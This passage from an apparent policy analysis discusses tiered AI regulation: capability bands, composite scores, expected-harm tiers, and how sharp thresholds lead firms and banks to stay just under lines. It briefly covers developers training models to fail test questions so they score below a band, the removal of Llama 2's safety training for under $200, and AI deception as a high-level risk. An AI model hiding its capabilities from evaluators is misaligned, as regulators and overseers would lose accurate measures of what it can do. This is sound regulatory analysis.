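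A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for possessing the trained model and for deploying it. Three randomly chosen judges would decide each application within 60 days, using a scoring guide that includes protection against theft and the risk of the system spreading by itself. Mowshowitz liked many items in the guide but disliked the scoring, because a company could spend a large sum on a model without knowing how many points it needed for approval.

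The bill does not define its highest tier, which covers systems of extremely high concern. The agency would have 12 months after the bill's passage to write the definition and 30 months to write the deployment rules. Mowshowitz objected that the drafters should at least have suggested a definition. Without one, companies cannot plan for the tier that would burden them most, and Congress would vote on the schedule without knowing where its most important threshold lies.

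### How many bands, and where they start

The Institute has five tiers and the Center's bill has four. With more bands, each step up can be smaller, but more models end up close to a boundary. Suppose graders can measure a composite score to within 3 points, and models' scores are spread evenly. If the bands are 25 points wide, about a quarter of models lie within 3 points of a boundary. If they are 10 points wide, 60% do, and most developers would have grounds to dispute their band.

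*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts organized by the University of Oxford, recommends a safety buffer for borderline cases. If the boundary is 75% and a measured score could be off by 3 points, the regulator would apply the higher band from a measured score of 72%. Every model with a true score above 75% would then be placed in the higher band. However, a developer whose model has a true score of 70% might have to accept extra duties because the measured score was too high. Duties would still jump at a single score, now 72%, but most errors would lead to too much caution instead of too little. Caputo and colleagues recommend wider buffers in the higher tiers, where a mistake could do more harm.

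How many developers the law covers depends on where duties begin. The Institute's first duties apply to any system with one strong trait, including self-driving cars, trading bots and AlphaFold. Read literally, this rule would require Google DeepMind to get a safety audit in every country where scientists use AlphaFold. Aguirre's version is less strict, requiring a safety case in tier 1 only where the system's risk and use call for one.

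The Center for AI Policy changed its mind about where regulation should begin. Mowshowitz thought a threshold of 10²⁴ operations was too low even in 2024. A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new model bill that exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. This would spare almost every company the paperwork, but the regulator wouldn't see a model until its developer had spent $1 billion on training, and would lose much of the early warning that makes bands attractive.

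A schedule also has to specify whether higher tiers keep the duties of lower ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, does this in one sentence. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers in each higher tier must also meet every requirement of the tiers below, apart from stated exceptions. The Institute's table is less clear. It lists audits with red-teaming in tier 1 and a numerical risk estimate in tier 2, so a company could argue that the estimate replaces the audit. Aguirre lists both in tier 2, which makes clear that both are required.

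### Which duties suit which band

Reporting can start in the lowest band because it takes little work. A developer already knows who is training a model, where, and with how much compute, and can put this on a form. The form can be longer in higher bands, but it must only require information that developers have when they file it. The Center's 2024 bill would have required a system's final test scores in the plan that a developer files before training, which Mowshowitz found strange because no developer could know them yet.

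Testing is harder to scale down because much of its cost is fixed. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners handle viruses needs the same rooms, volunteers and safety staff however many users the model has. A regulator can ask for cheap automated tests in a low band and save laboratory trials for models that do well on those tests. The trials have to begin at least one band below the point where the regulator expects real danger, or the results will arrive too late to be useful.

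Security should be in place before a model has a score. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model for good. Secure buildings and networks take a long time to set up, and adding them after a theft is too late. Caputo and colleagues therefore want protection against theft to begin when training does. At that stage nobody can test the finished model, so the band has to come from a forecast based on compute, data and design. The developer can check the forecast during training and again at the end.

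A ban on deployment is all or nothing, but weaker limits on access can come in steps. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose letting anyone download and use simple models for learning, even anonymously. Users of stronger models would register and identify themselves. Only vetted organizations could use the most capable systems, and the provider would record what they did. Toh and Jain also set a ceiling above these three tiers, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system under any conditions. Like the Institute, they combine a gradual schedule with a bright line at the top.

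No later rule can undo the publication of a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user or repair a safeguard the same day, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200. If a schedule permits publication in a low band, whoever assigns a model to that band therefore needs to be fairly sure that it belongs there.

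### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models each have an AGI score of 70%. The even model earns 7 of the 10 points in every ability. The uneven model earns all 10 points in six abilities, including general knowledge and reasoning, but only 3 points each for working memory, memory retrieval and speed, and 1 point for storing long-term memories. Separate tests show that the uneven model can guide a beginner through dangerous work with viruses and that the even model cannot.

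The AGI score is an average, so it does not distinguish between the two models. Biology counts only as part of general knowledge, which can add at most 10 points, however dangerous the knowledge is.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes averages for a different reason. It argues that a system that fails completely at long-term memory is not general, whatever its other scores. It proposes using the generalized mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root of that average. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to weak abilities, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

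With *p* = −1, the uneven model scores 10 ÷ (6/100 + 3/30 + 1/10), or about 38%. The even model stays at 70% under every version because all its scores are the same. The table shows where each rule would put the two models in the earlier invented schedule, with bands starting at 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

| Rule | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70%: reporting and testing | 70%: reporting and testing |
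| Generalized mean, *p* = −1 | 70%: reporting and testing | 38%: reporting only |
| Lowest ability | 70%: reporting and testing | 10%: no duties |
| Average with a biology override | 70%: reporting and testing | Moves up a band: some limits on deployment as well |

The lowest-ability rule frees the developer of the more dangerous model from all duties because the model has a bad memory. The rule is a poor guide to danger, because an attacker needs only the model's strengths and can keep notes to make up for its memory. It is reasonable for deciding whether a system is AGI, since a general system should not have large gaps. Morris and colleagues also worry that a model that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be more dangerous than one that learns both together.

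An override solves this problem by letting one dangerous ability move a model into a higher band, whatever its average. Toh and Jain's whole system works this way. They rate a model from 1 to 3 on four things: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The model's tier is the highest of these ratings. A model rated 2, 1, 3 and 1 goes into tier 3, although its average is below 2. A company cannot lower the tier by calling its product educational.

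One reason to use a composite score alongside overrides is to limit the cost of testing. An override based on a biology test can't apply until somebody runs the test, and requiring it of every small developer would be wasteful. A composite score can identify the models capable enough to be worth testing, and the override can then act on the results. The Center's 2024 bill takes a similar approach, but uses training compute instead of a score to determine who must test each month. A single high result then determines who needs permits.

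A broad score may also warn of dangers that nobody has written a test for. This benefit is less certain, because a high score doesn't identify the danger. A high score still gives a regulator a reason to look more closely.

### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

A threshold can be useful even though, as critics can fairly say, nothing special happens to a model at 50% or at 10²⁴ operations. The same is true of a speed limit. A driver at 51 kilometers an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but a limit of 50 makes a town safer and lets drivers know what the police will enforce. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) proposes three tiers of duties for regulating systems that infer what people think or feel, based on seven yes-or-no questions. He is open that the tiers are a way of classifying cases, and he doesn't claim that science has calibrated them.

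Counting strong traits avoids an arbitrary number, but inspectors still have to judge whether each trait is strong. The Institute counts a system as autonomous if it works without "significant human oversight", and two inspectors could disagree about whether a daily check by an engineer is significant. A disagreement over one trait is enough to change the tier. Autonomy and generality also come in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out several levels of generality for AI agents, while the Institute only distinguishes strong from not strong.

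The arbitrariness matters more when crossing a boundary has larger consequences. If crossing it means filling in a longer form, a developer placed on the wrong side loses little. The step from tier 2 to tier 3 in the Institute's schedule can make a company lose its product, so that boundary needs a much better justification than the one between tiers 0 and 1. As a partial remedy for doubtful cases, Toh and Jain suggest that a system may be placed in the next tier up until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe. This gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence quickly, but it also favors large companies that can afford to do so.

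### Does a low band mean that a model is safe?

Customers and officials may take a low band as proof that a model is safe. A band's name can encourage this, as "low-concern" does in the Center's bill. But tests show only the least a model can do. Caputo and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of capability tests, along with "jagged" profiles like that of the uneven model. A better prompt or new software may bring out abilities that the testers missed, even after release, when many people are using the model.

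A product with a narrow purpose may still have broad abilities. The Center's 2024 bill has a fast-track form of less than two pages for products such as weather forecasting tools, economic forecasting tools and image generators. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, saw a large gap here, because a powerful model that learns to forecast supply and demand might have to learn a great deal about how the world works and could gain broad abilities as a result.

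Risks also change in kind from one level to the next. Morris and colleagues expect most harm from weaker systems to come from people misusing them, while deception by the AI becomes a greater concern at the highest levels. Some risks shrink as capability rises, because an expert-level system makes fewer mistakes than a beginner-level one. A low band is therefore better understood as a list of the developer's current duties. The regulator can reinforce this by naming bands after their duties, retesting models when new methods appear, and keeping the power to move a model up after release.

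### Boundaries set by expected harm

The experts at the Oxford meeting in 2025 considered basing tiers on expected harm rather than capability, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Capability tests measure what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on who can use it, what they want, and how well its safeguards work. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend using expected harm where possible.

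In one example from Caputo and colleagues, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. Where the lines go would depend on how much risk people are willing to take, and Caputo and colleagues want the public and governments, not AI companies, to decide this.

Under this approach, a very capable model with strong safeguards could be in a lower tier than a weaker model whose weights anyone can download. A model could also move up a tier without changing, for instance if a skilled terrorist group appeared or somebody published a new jailbreak, neither of which would change a composite score.

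A regulator can also use expected harm to weigh the price of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance by a tenth saves $10 million a year on average and would be well worth $500,000. The company could choose any mix of safeguards that brought its total expected harm below the limit, an arrangement Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget. The regulator could instead prescribe particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature or if officials do not trust companies to calculate the risk honestly, and they suggest requiring every company to protect its model weights against theft.

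The 1% is the weak point in this estimate, because nobody has records on AI-assisted attacks comparable to the decades of records that nuclear engineers have on pumps and valves. Two analysts could reasonably put the chance at 0.1% and 5%, which would make the expected harm either $10 million or $500 million. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the most promising place to start, because attacks are frequent, organizations already report them, and small incidents are likely to come before large ones. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as losing control of an AI, they would describe a few representative scenarios and assign a tier according to how much of a scenario had come true. If even that is impossible, they would return to tiers based on capability.

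A legislature can also use both measures in one schedule, as the Institute does in tier 2. The system's traits determine which kind of assessment the company must submit, and the estimated risk of major harm determines whether it may release the system. A company would have trouble avoiding the assessment by estimating its risk as low, because the duty to submit one depends on what the system can do. The company would still write the first draft of the estimate, so the national authority would need enough experts of its own to find the mistakes.

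## What it costs to cross a line

A badly designed income tax can leave people worse off for earning one more cent. In an example from the tax scholar Shaviro (2010), a 10% tax applies only to people who earn $100,000 or more, but it applies to their whole income. Somebody whose income rises from $99,999.99 to $100,000 would go from owing nothing to owing $10,000. Economists call a jump like this a notch. Ordinary tax brackets avoid it because the higher rate applies only to income above the boundary. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, estimates that at least half of the undergraduates who start his public finance class think American tax brackets are notches.

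A legal line for AI, including a boundary between two bands, is a notch if crossing it brings the same duties no matter how far above the line the model is.

### Why some developers stop short

Suppose a law imposes duties on any model with an AGI score of 80% or more, and meeting them costs the developer $60 million, perhaps through tests, security work and a delayed release. Suppose also that each extra point adds $10 million to the developer's profit, after development costs. A developer planning a model that scores 83% would earn $30 million from the last three points, but the duties would cost it $60 million. It would be $30 million better off stopping just under 80%.

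| Planned score | Profit lost by stopping just under 80 | Duties avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | $10 million | $60 million | Stop |
| 83 | $30 million | $60 million | Stop |
| 86 | $60 million | $60 million | Either |
| 90 | $100 million | $60 million | Cross |

The same calculation works for any line. Let *T* be the threshold, *C* the cost of the duties, *v* the value of each point, and *s* the planned score. Stopping just under the line costs the developer *v*(*s* − *T*) and saves it *C*. Stopping is therefore more profitable when *s* is below *T* + *C*/*v*, which in this example is 80 + 60/10, or 86. If every developer followed this rule, nobody would release a model scoring between 80 and 86, and unusually many models would score just under 80.

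In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) built a more detailed model of this kind for Pakistan's income tax, which had many notches. Incomes in a range just above each notch made no sense for anybody, because a person could work less and take home more by dropping to the notch. In a second range above that, earning more brought higher take-home pay than stopping at the notch, but not enough to make up for the extra work.

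Suppose the $10 million profit on each point consists of $15 million in revenue minus $5 million in development costs. Between 80 and 84, the extra revenue does not cover the duties. Between 84 and 86, it covers the duties but not the development costs as well. A developer that is still planning its model would stop short of the line in either case. But a developer that has already built a model scoring 85 has spent the development money whether or not it releases the model. The last five points bring in $75 million, which is more than the duties cost, so it does better to release the model and pay for the duties. A line therefore holds back more developers if they know about it before they start training.

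*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013), the final version of the study, concludes that notches can change behavior a great deal even when people are not very sensitive to tax rates, because the incentive is so large. For the developer planning a score of 83, the duties work like a 200% tax on the last three points. In practice, the response at the line would be less sharp than the formula suggests. Many Pakistani taxpayers stayed in ranges that made no sense for them, often because they did not understand the tax. A developer also cannot aim for an exact score when both training and grading are uncertain.

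### Splitting the cost over three lines

A legislature could spread the same $60 million of duties over lines at 70, 80 and 90, with $20 million at each. The range above each line in which developers would hold back then shrinks to 20/10, or 2 points. Developers planning scores of 70 to 72, 80 to 82 or 90 to 92 would stop below the line, and everyone else would build what they had planned.

Suppose there is one developer for each point on the scale. Six developers hold back under either design, because three ranges of 2 points cover as much of the scale as one range of 6. But they fall short of their plans by an average of 3 points under the single line, for a total of 18, and by an average of 1 point under the three lines, for a total of 6. In general, splitting the cost equally over *n* lines divides the total shortfall by *n*.

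This result assumes that every point is worth the same. If a point were worth $2 million, the range above the single line would be 30 points wide and would run past the top of the scale, so no developer would cross. At $30 million a point, the range would be 2 points wide. The same duties can therefore keep a small company with few customers from crossing and barely affect a large one. A developer competing to have the best model may also value the last few points far more than the earlier ones, and would then cross a line that stopped a developer in tenth place.

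The effect of the lines also depends on the scores developers are aiming for. If they all plan to score 84, the single line lowers each score by 4 points, while the three lines lower none. If they all plan to score 91, the single line has no effect, but the line at 90 lowers each score by 1 point. A regulator who knew what the next group of models would score could place the lines accordingly, but later models might score differently.

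The lines must also be far enough apart to work separately. If the legislature put them at 80, 81 and 82, a developer planning to score 85 would save $60 million and lose $50 million by staying under all three, as it would with a single line at 80. In this example, the lines need to be more than 2 points apart.

Finally, splitting the duties might cost more in total, since a developer could have to repeat some work at each line. If the three sets of duties cost $30 million each, the ranges would be 3 points wide and the total shortfall would be 13.5 points. This is still less than 18, but much of the benefit would be lost.

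### How many lines are worth having

Every line costs money to run, because the regulator has to write a standard, keep the tests up to date, grade models near the boundary and handle appeals, and companies have to pay staff to handle compliance. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats this as a question of how precise a law should be, because precision affects both legal costs and people's behavior.

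Let *A* be the distortion caused by a single line and *F* the cost of running each line. With *n* lines, the total cost is *A*/*n* + *nF*. In the example, *A* is the 18 points of shortfall. If each line costs $20 million to run, the value of 2 points, then *F* is 2.

| Lines | Distortion | Cost of running them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
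| 5 | 3.6 | 10 | 13.6 |

Three lines are best in this example, because the third removes 3 points of distortion and costs 2, while a fourth would remove only 1.5 points for the same cost. In general, the best number of lines is close to the square root of *A*/*F*, which here is the square root of 9. A legislature does not need to find it exactly, because two or four lines cost only slightly more than three, although a single line costs much more.

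Heavier duties justify more lines. If the duties cost $120 million instead of $60 million, twice as many developers hold back and they fall short by twice as much, so *A* rises to 72 and the best number of lines rises to six. Having fewer developers justifies fewer lines. With one developer for every 5 points on the scale, *A* is 3.6, and a single line has a total cost of 5.6, slightly less than the 5.8 for two. Since only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, this supports drawing few lines near the top of the scale.

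The formula leaves out a difference between taxes and duties. A tax moves money to the government, whereas duties use up staff time and computing power. A developer that stays below the line therefore saves those resources, but the public loses whatever the tests would have revealed. A fuller estimate of *A* would include both the saving and the loss.

### Duties that do not match the risk

A single line also gives very different models the same duties. Suppose that risk rises steadily with the score, and that the justified cost of duties rises with it, from nothing at 65 to $60 million at 95, or $2 million per point.

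| Score | Duties that match the risk | One line at 80 | Lines at 70, 80 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| 72 | $14 million | $0 | $20 million |
| 79 | $28 million | $0 | $20 million |
| 81 | $32 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| 88 | $46 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| 94 | $58 million | $60 million | $60 million |

With the single line, the duties are $28 million too light for the model scoring 79 and $28 million too heavy for the model scoring 81. With three lines, both errors shrink to $8 million. The average error between 65 and 95 falls from $15 million to $5 million, the same two-thirds reduction as in the shortfall. A legislature that cares about this mismatch can count it as part of *A*, which strengthens the case for more lines.

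The US Gas Guzzler Tax has a similar mismatch. It falls in steps as a car's fuel economy improves, so at certain points an extra tenth of a mile per gallon saves about $800 in tax on average. Slemrod reports that he and James Sallee studied fuel economy steps in the United States and Canada, and calculated that the incentive near a step was $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, while the benefit to society was $800 for each extra mile per gallon. They found that the changes carmakers made to reach the next step cost more than they were worth to society. Away from the steps, carmakers had little reason to improve fuel economy.

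However, the risk from AI may jump when a model gains a dangerous ability, rather than rise steadily. A jump in duties is then appropriate, but an override for that ability can trigger it more accurately than a line on the composite score.

### Should duties rise smoothly?

With enough lines, each step becomes so small that duties rise almost continuously. The legal scholar Adam Kolber made the general case for this in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is smooth if a small change in what it measures changes the legal result slightly, and bumpy if most changes have no effect but crossing a threshold changes the result sharply.

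*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) applies the idea to punishment. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A dealer 1,001 feet away gets no extra time, despite being almost as much to blame as one just inside the limit. Kolber calls the gap between the sentence people deserve and the nearest one available a "rounding error", and thinks the law has more of these errors than it needs.

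A smooth law can be just as precise as a bumpy one. Kolber compares a flat $100 fine for speeding with a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit. Drivers can know exactly what they will pay under either. An AI law could require a developer to spend $2 million on testing and security for each point its model scores above 65. A developer that earns $10 million from each point would still keep $8 million of it, so it would never gain by keeping the score lower.

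Legislatures have used sliding scales. In 2010, the German tax rate on each extra euro rose continuously from 14% to 24% for incomes between €8,004 and €13,469. Most American states once denied accident victims any compensation if they were even slightly at fault, but now reduce the payment according to their share of the blame. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that legislatures could often replace sharp lines with sliding scales.

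Some AI duties could rise in this way, such as the hours that outside testers spend with a model or the number of customers who get early access. Others could not, because a developer either notifies the regulator or does not, and even a short first laboratory trial is expensive. Kolber recognizes the same limit in criminal law, where the difference between zero nights in prison and one is much greater than the difference between 999 and 1,000.

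#### The defense of sharp lines

Kolber also accepts that smooth laws often cost more to apply. A court usually spends less deciding whether somebody crossed a line than deciding exactly how far they went. Slemrod compares this to grading. If a professor gives marks from 0 to 100, every student has a reason to argue for an extra mark. With letter grades, only students near a boundary do, but they argue harder. Under the formula for AI, every developer above 65 could save $2 million by getting a point removed from its score. Under the single line, most developers have nothing to dispute, but a developer at 80 could save $60 million the same way. A regulator would probably see fewer but much harder-fought appeals with the single line.

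Predictability is a weaker argument for the single line. Kolber notes that minimum and maximum sentences make punishment more predictable by limiting the judge's discretion, but a published formula leaves a regulator no more discretion than a line does. A developer planning a model with a score of 50 knows it will owe nothing under either. A developer planning to score 79 can predict its costs better under the formula, because a 2-point error would cost it $4 million, compared with $60 million under the line.

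The same applies to lawmakers' mistakes. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, points out that a misplaced line does little damage if the law is smooth. If lawmakers start the formula 3 points too high, developers above that point spend $6 million too little. If they put the single line 3 points too high, the models in between escape all $60 million of duties. He concedes that a sharp distinction can still be better when police officers have to apply it quickly. A regulator with weeks to examine a model needs that simplicity less, although a small company may value it when checking whether the law applies to them.

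A sharp line may also get more attention. Slemrod finds that notches are worse than smoother taxes unless they are cheaper to run or easier to notice and understand, and he says there is little evidence on how well people do either. In *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, Rasmusen (1995) argues on theoretical grounds that the best penalty does not always rise smoothly with the harm done.

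#### Can models be ranked at all?

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, reply to Kolber that a smooth law requires ranking cases, which is often impossible. They borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Endicott about what counts as a crowd. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park and six people shouting together outside a government building are both borderline crowds. Adding a seventh person to the shouting group makes it more of a crowd than it was, but not clearly more of a crowd than the people in the park. Numbers and density both matter, and there is no correct way to combine them.

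Katz and Sandroni make the same objection to indexes that combine several criteria, and the AGI score is such an index. The even and uneven models described earlier both score 70% because each of the ten abilities counts for 10 points. If general knowledge and reasoning counted for 20 points each and the other eight abilities for 7.5, the even model would still score 70%, but the uneven one would score 77.5% and move into the band that starts at 75%, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

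This is a good argument for a single line at 100%. A model with full marks in every ability scores 100% whatever the weights, whereas the weights affect most scores in the middle. But the argument does not support a single line at 80%, which depends on the weights as much as any band does. Even in the middle, the weights sometimes cannot change which model ranks higher. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The objection is strongest when each model beats the other in some abilities.

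### Lower capability or only a lower score

The calculations so far treat each lost point of capability as a loss, but a safety regulator may want developers to limit capability. If models above 80 are dangerous and no test or safeguard can make them safe, a developer that stops at 79 has done what the law intended. The 18-point shortfall under the single line is then a benefit, and splitting the duties over three lines would remove most of that benefit. A regulator who wants restraint should therefore prefer a large jump in duties, while one who mainly wants test results should prefer small steps, because a developer that stays under a testing line has no results to report.

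Restraint makes people safer only if the model is really less capable of doing harm. Tax law has many examples of sellers changing a product just enough to move it across a line. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, a tax advantage for motorcycles led to three-wheeled ones with benches for up to eight passengers. An AI developer could likewise lower a model's score from 84 to 79 in several ways.

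| What the developer does | What happens to the model | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a weaker model | It becomes less capable overall | Probably safer |
| Removes its ability to understand speech | It loses a mostly harmless skill | Almost none |
| Trains it to fail some test questions | It keeps its abilities but scores lower | Worse, because it also escapes the duties |

Cheating on the test may also be cheaper than building a weaker model. Suppose hiding each point of capability costs a developer $4 million in work and lost quality. Dividing $60 million by $4 million gives 15 points, so any developer with a model between 80 and 95 would gain by cheating. With three lines, developers would gain by cheating only within 5 points above each line. A developer with a true score of 84 would still hide 4 points to get under 80, but it would have to carry out the duties of the band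 that starts at 70.

Slemrod argues that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, then by changing their accounting, and least readily by changing how much they work or save. Investors rushed to sell assets in late 1986, before the top US tax rate on capital gains rose from 20% to 28% in 1987. Developers might similarly hurry to release models before a law took effect, and look for ways to lower the models' scores before giving up any of their useful abilities.

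Independent records can help separate real changes from false ones. Kleven and Waseem compared the income Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, which are harder to falsify. They estimated that about two-thirds of the response to the notches was real and the rest came from changes in what people reported. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's own test results with those of outside testers who choose their own questions.

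The location of the line can help too. Slemrod describes work with Henrik Kleven on products that companies design to fit just inside a low-tax category. They suggest putting the line close enough to the ordinary low-tax product that such designs are not worthwhile. If models become dangerous at 80, a line at 80 encourages developers to build models that score 79.9. With the line at 74, developers who planned scores of 74 to 80 would stop below 74, leaving a 6-point margin before the danger begins.

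Fines can make cheating less attractive, but they have to be large if cheating is hard to detect. If a developer saves $60 million by hiding its model's abilities and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $600 million to offset the expected gain, ignoring the cost of hiding them. If cheating let the developer evade only one of three lines and saved it $20 million, a fine of $200 million would be enough.

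## Do firms stay just under a line?

If crossing a line is expensive, we would expect some firms to stop just short of it. The result is an unusually large number of firms or products just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. French employers, large banks and the chipmaker Nvidia have all stayed just under a line. The American program for cleaning up hazardous waste is a contrasting case, because the government chose its line only after scoring the first sites.

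### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, an employer of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. Far more French firms had 49 employees than 50.

*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these rules from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007. It used an economic model, in which better managers run larger firms, to predict how many firms of each size there would be without the rules. It then estimated the cost from the difference between the predicted and real numbers, and found that the rules cost a firm the same as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

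For a firm with 50 workers, this is only slightly more than one person's wages. It can still stop a firm from growing, because when a firm is close to its best size, one more worker adds barely more to its income than he or she costs. The owner therefore loses very little by staying at 49 and avoids the whole burden.

The rules also affect people who work elsewhere. Larger firms hire fewer workers. Smaller firms hire some of the people the larger firms would have employed if wages can fall, but more people stay unemployed if wages cannot fall enough. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain.

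These totals are much less certain than the bunching itself. In a 2013 draft based on fewer years of data, Garicano and colleagues estimated a loss of less than 1% of GDP with flexible wages and more than 5% with rigid ones. Some firms may have undercounted their workers instead of staying small, since the bunching is clearer in the headcounts firms reported in their tax accounts than in payroll records. Pakistani taxpayers likewise responded to notches partly by changing what they declared.

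France has so many firms that a gap in firm sizes at 50 workers is easy to see, and each firm can count its workers and add them one at a time. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they cannot increase capability in such exact amounts.

### Bands on a composite score for banks

The largest banks are already regulated under a system much like bands on an AI capability score. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, began scoring banks by how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system. Banks with high scores face a capital surcharge, which means they must get more of their funding from shareholders instead of lenders so that they can absorb larger losses.

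The score combines 13 indicators in five groups, each worth 20%. The groups cover a bank's size, links with other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere. On most indicators, a bank's score is its share of the world total in hundredths of a percent. For example, a bank with 3% of the world's privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) would get 300 points on that indicator. The indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so it would add 20 points to the bank's total.

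| Total score | Capital surcharge |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The percentages apply to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its total loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily. If a bank has €1 trillion of these and its score rises from 229 to 230, it needs another €5 billion of capital. The bank can still lend this money out, but shareholders, who provide it, usually expect a higher return than lenders do. The European Central Bank (2023) warned that such jumps give banks a reason to lower their scores.

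Banks could stay just under a line without being smaller for most of the year. When European researchers examined the system in 2021, supervisors measured 10 of its 12 indicators only on the last day of a bank's financial year. Those 10 made up almost 87% of the score. A bank could shrink its business in December and expand again in January, a practice known as window dressing.

#### European banks at year-end

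Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik looked for this pattern in 166 European Union banks from late 2014 to early 2020 (*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, 2021). Official scores come out only once a year, so they estimated the scores for the other quarters from figures banks report to their supervisors.

They found that up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year without the year-end fall. Three would have joined the list of systemically important banks, and ten would have moved up a band. Together the 13 banks avoided about €31 billion in capital requirements, and several repeated the pattern year after year.

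Banks on the list lowered their scores by almost 20 points on average at the end of the year, and some by more than 70. Smaller banks that did not take part in the scoring exercise lowered theirs by about 5. Banks on the list that already faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one had little reason to shrink, and they behaved no differently from other large banks that reported scores.

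The number of banks that changed bands is less certain. A bank's score depends on its share of the world total, so Garcia and colleagues had to assume what banks outside Europe did between official reports. When they used estimated scores for every quarter, including the last, the number fell from 13 to 9. It fell to 5 when they also assumed that banks around the world contracted sharply at year-end.

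The study also could not show that the surcharge caused the falls. Some taxes and levies also depend on year-end figures, and a bank's customers may reduce their own business at that time. To separate these causes, researchers needed banks with the same year-end holidays and accounting dates but different reasons to worry about their scores.

#### Banks close to a boundary

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compared banks by their distance from a boundary. Its data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, including the years before supervisors began phasing in the surcharges in 2016. Fifteen of the banks were usually within 40 points below a boundary, while the other 55 were above one or further away.

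Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a boundary cut much more, by over 20% in 2019, while the other group behaved as before. After adjusting for differences such as size, type of business and country, the team estimated that being just below a boundary added 8 percentage points to the cut.

This is strong evidence that the boundaries changed what banks did. Another explanation would need an event that began at about the same time and mainly affected banks just below a boundary. However, the gap narrowed in 2020 and 2021 and was no longer statistically significant. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing backed by securities, were also weaker.

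Naylor and colleagues estimate that the system removes about €30 trillion of derivatives at year-end, or 5% of the world total. This is the contracts' face value, which is far larger than the amount banks could lose on them. The estimate may be too high. The study's printed formula adds the fall before year-end to the rebound afterwards, so a bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would score 20%. The text describes a score of 20% as a fall of one-fifth, but this bank's derivatives fell by only one-tenth. If the team used the formula as printed, the amount would be closer to €15 trillion.

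Banks just above a boundary mostly did not try to get below it. The team suggests that the banks expected supervisors, who can overrule the score, to move them back up. A regulator with a credible power to overrule an AI model's score might discourage firms from staying just under a line, even if it rarely used that power.

The banks that cut the most also ended up some distance below the boundary, because they could not be sure of their final score. AI developers would have the same reason to leave a margin if grading were uncertain. Bunching would then spread over several points and be harder to spot.

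The Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest American banks, disputes that its members do this. Its paper *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing by those banks. That is a very demanding standard, and the Forum represents the banks that pay the surcharge. The Forum is right that other economic forces can affect year-end figures, but comparing banks by their distance from a boundary largely deals with this problem.

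#### The Federal Reserve's narrower bands

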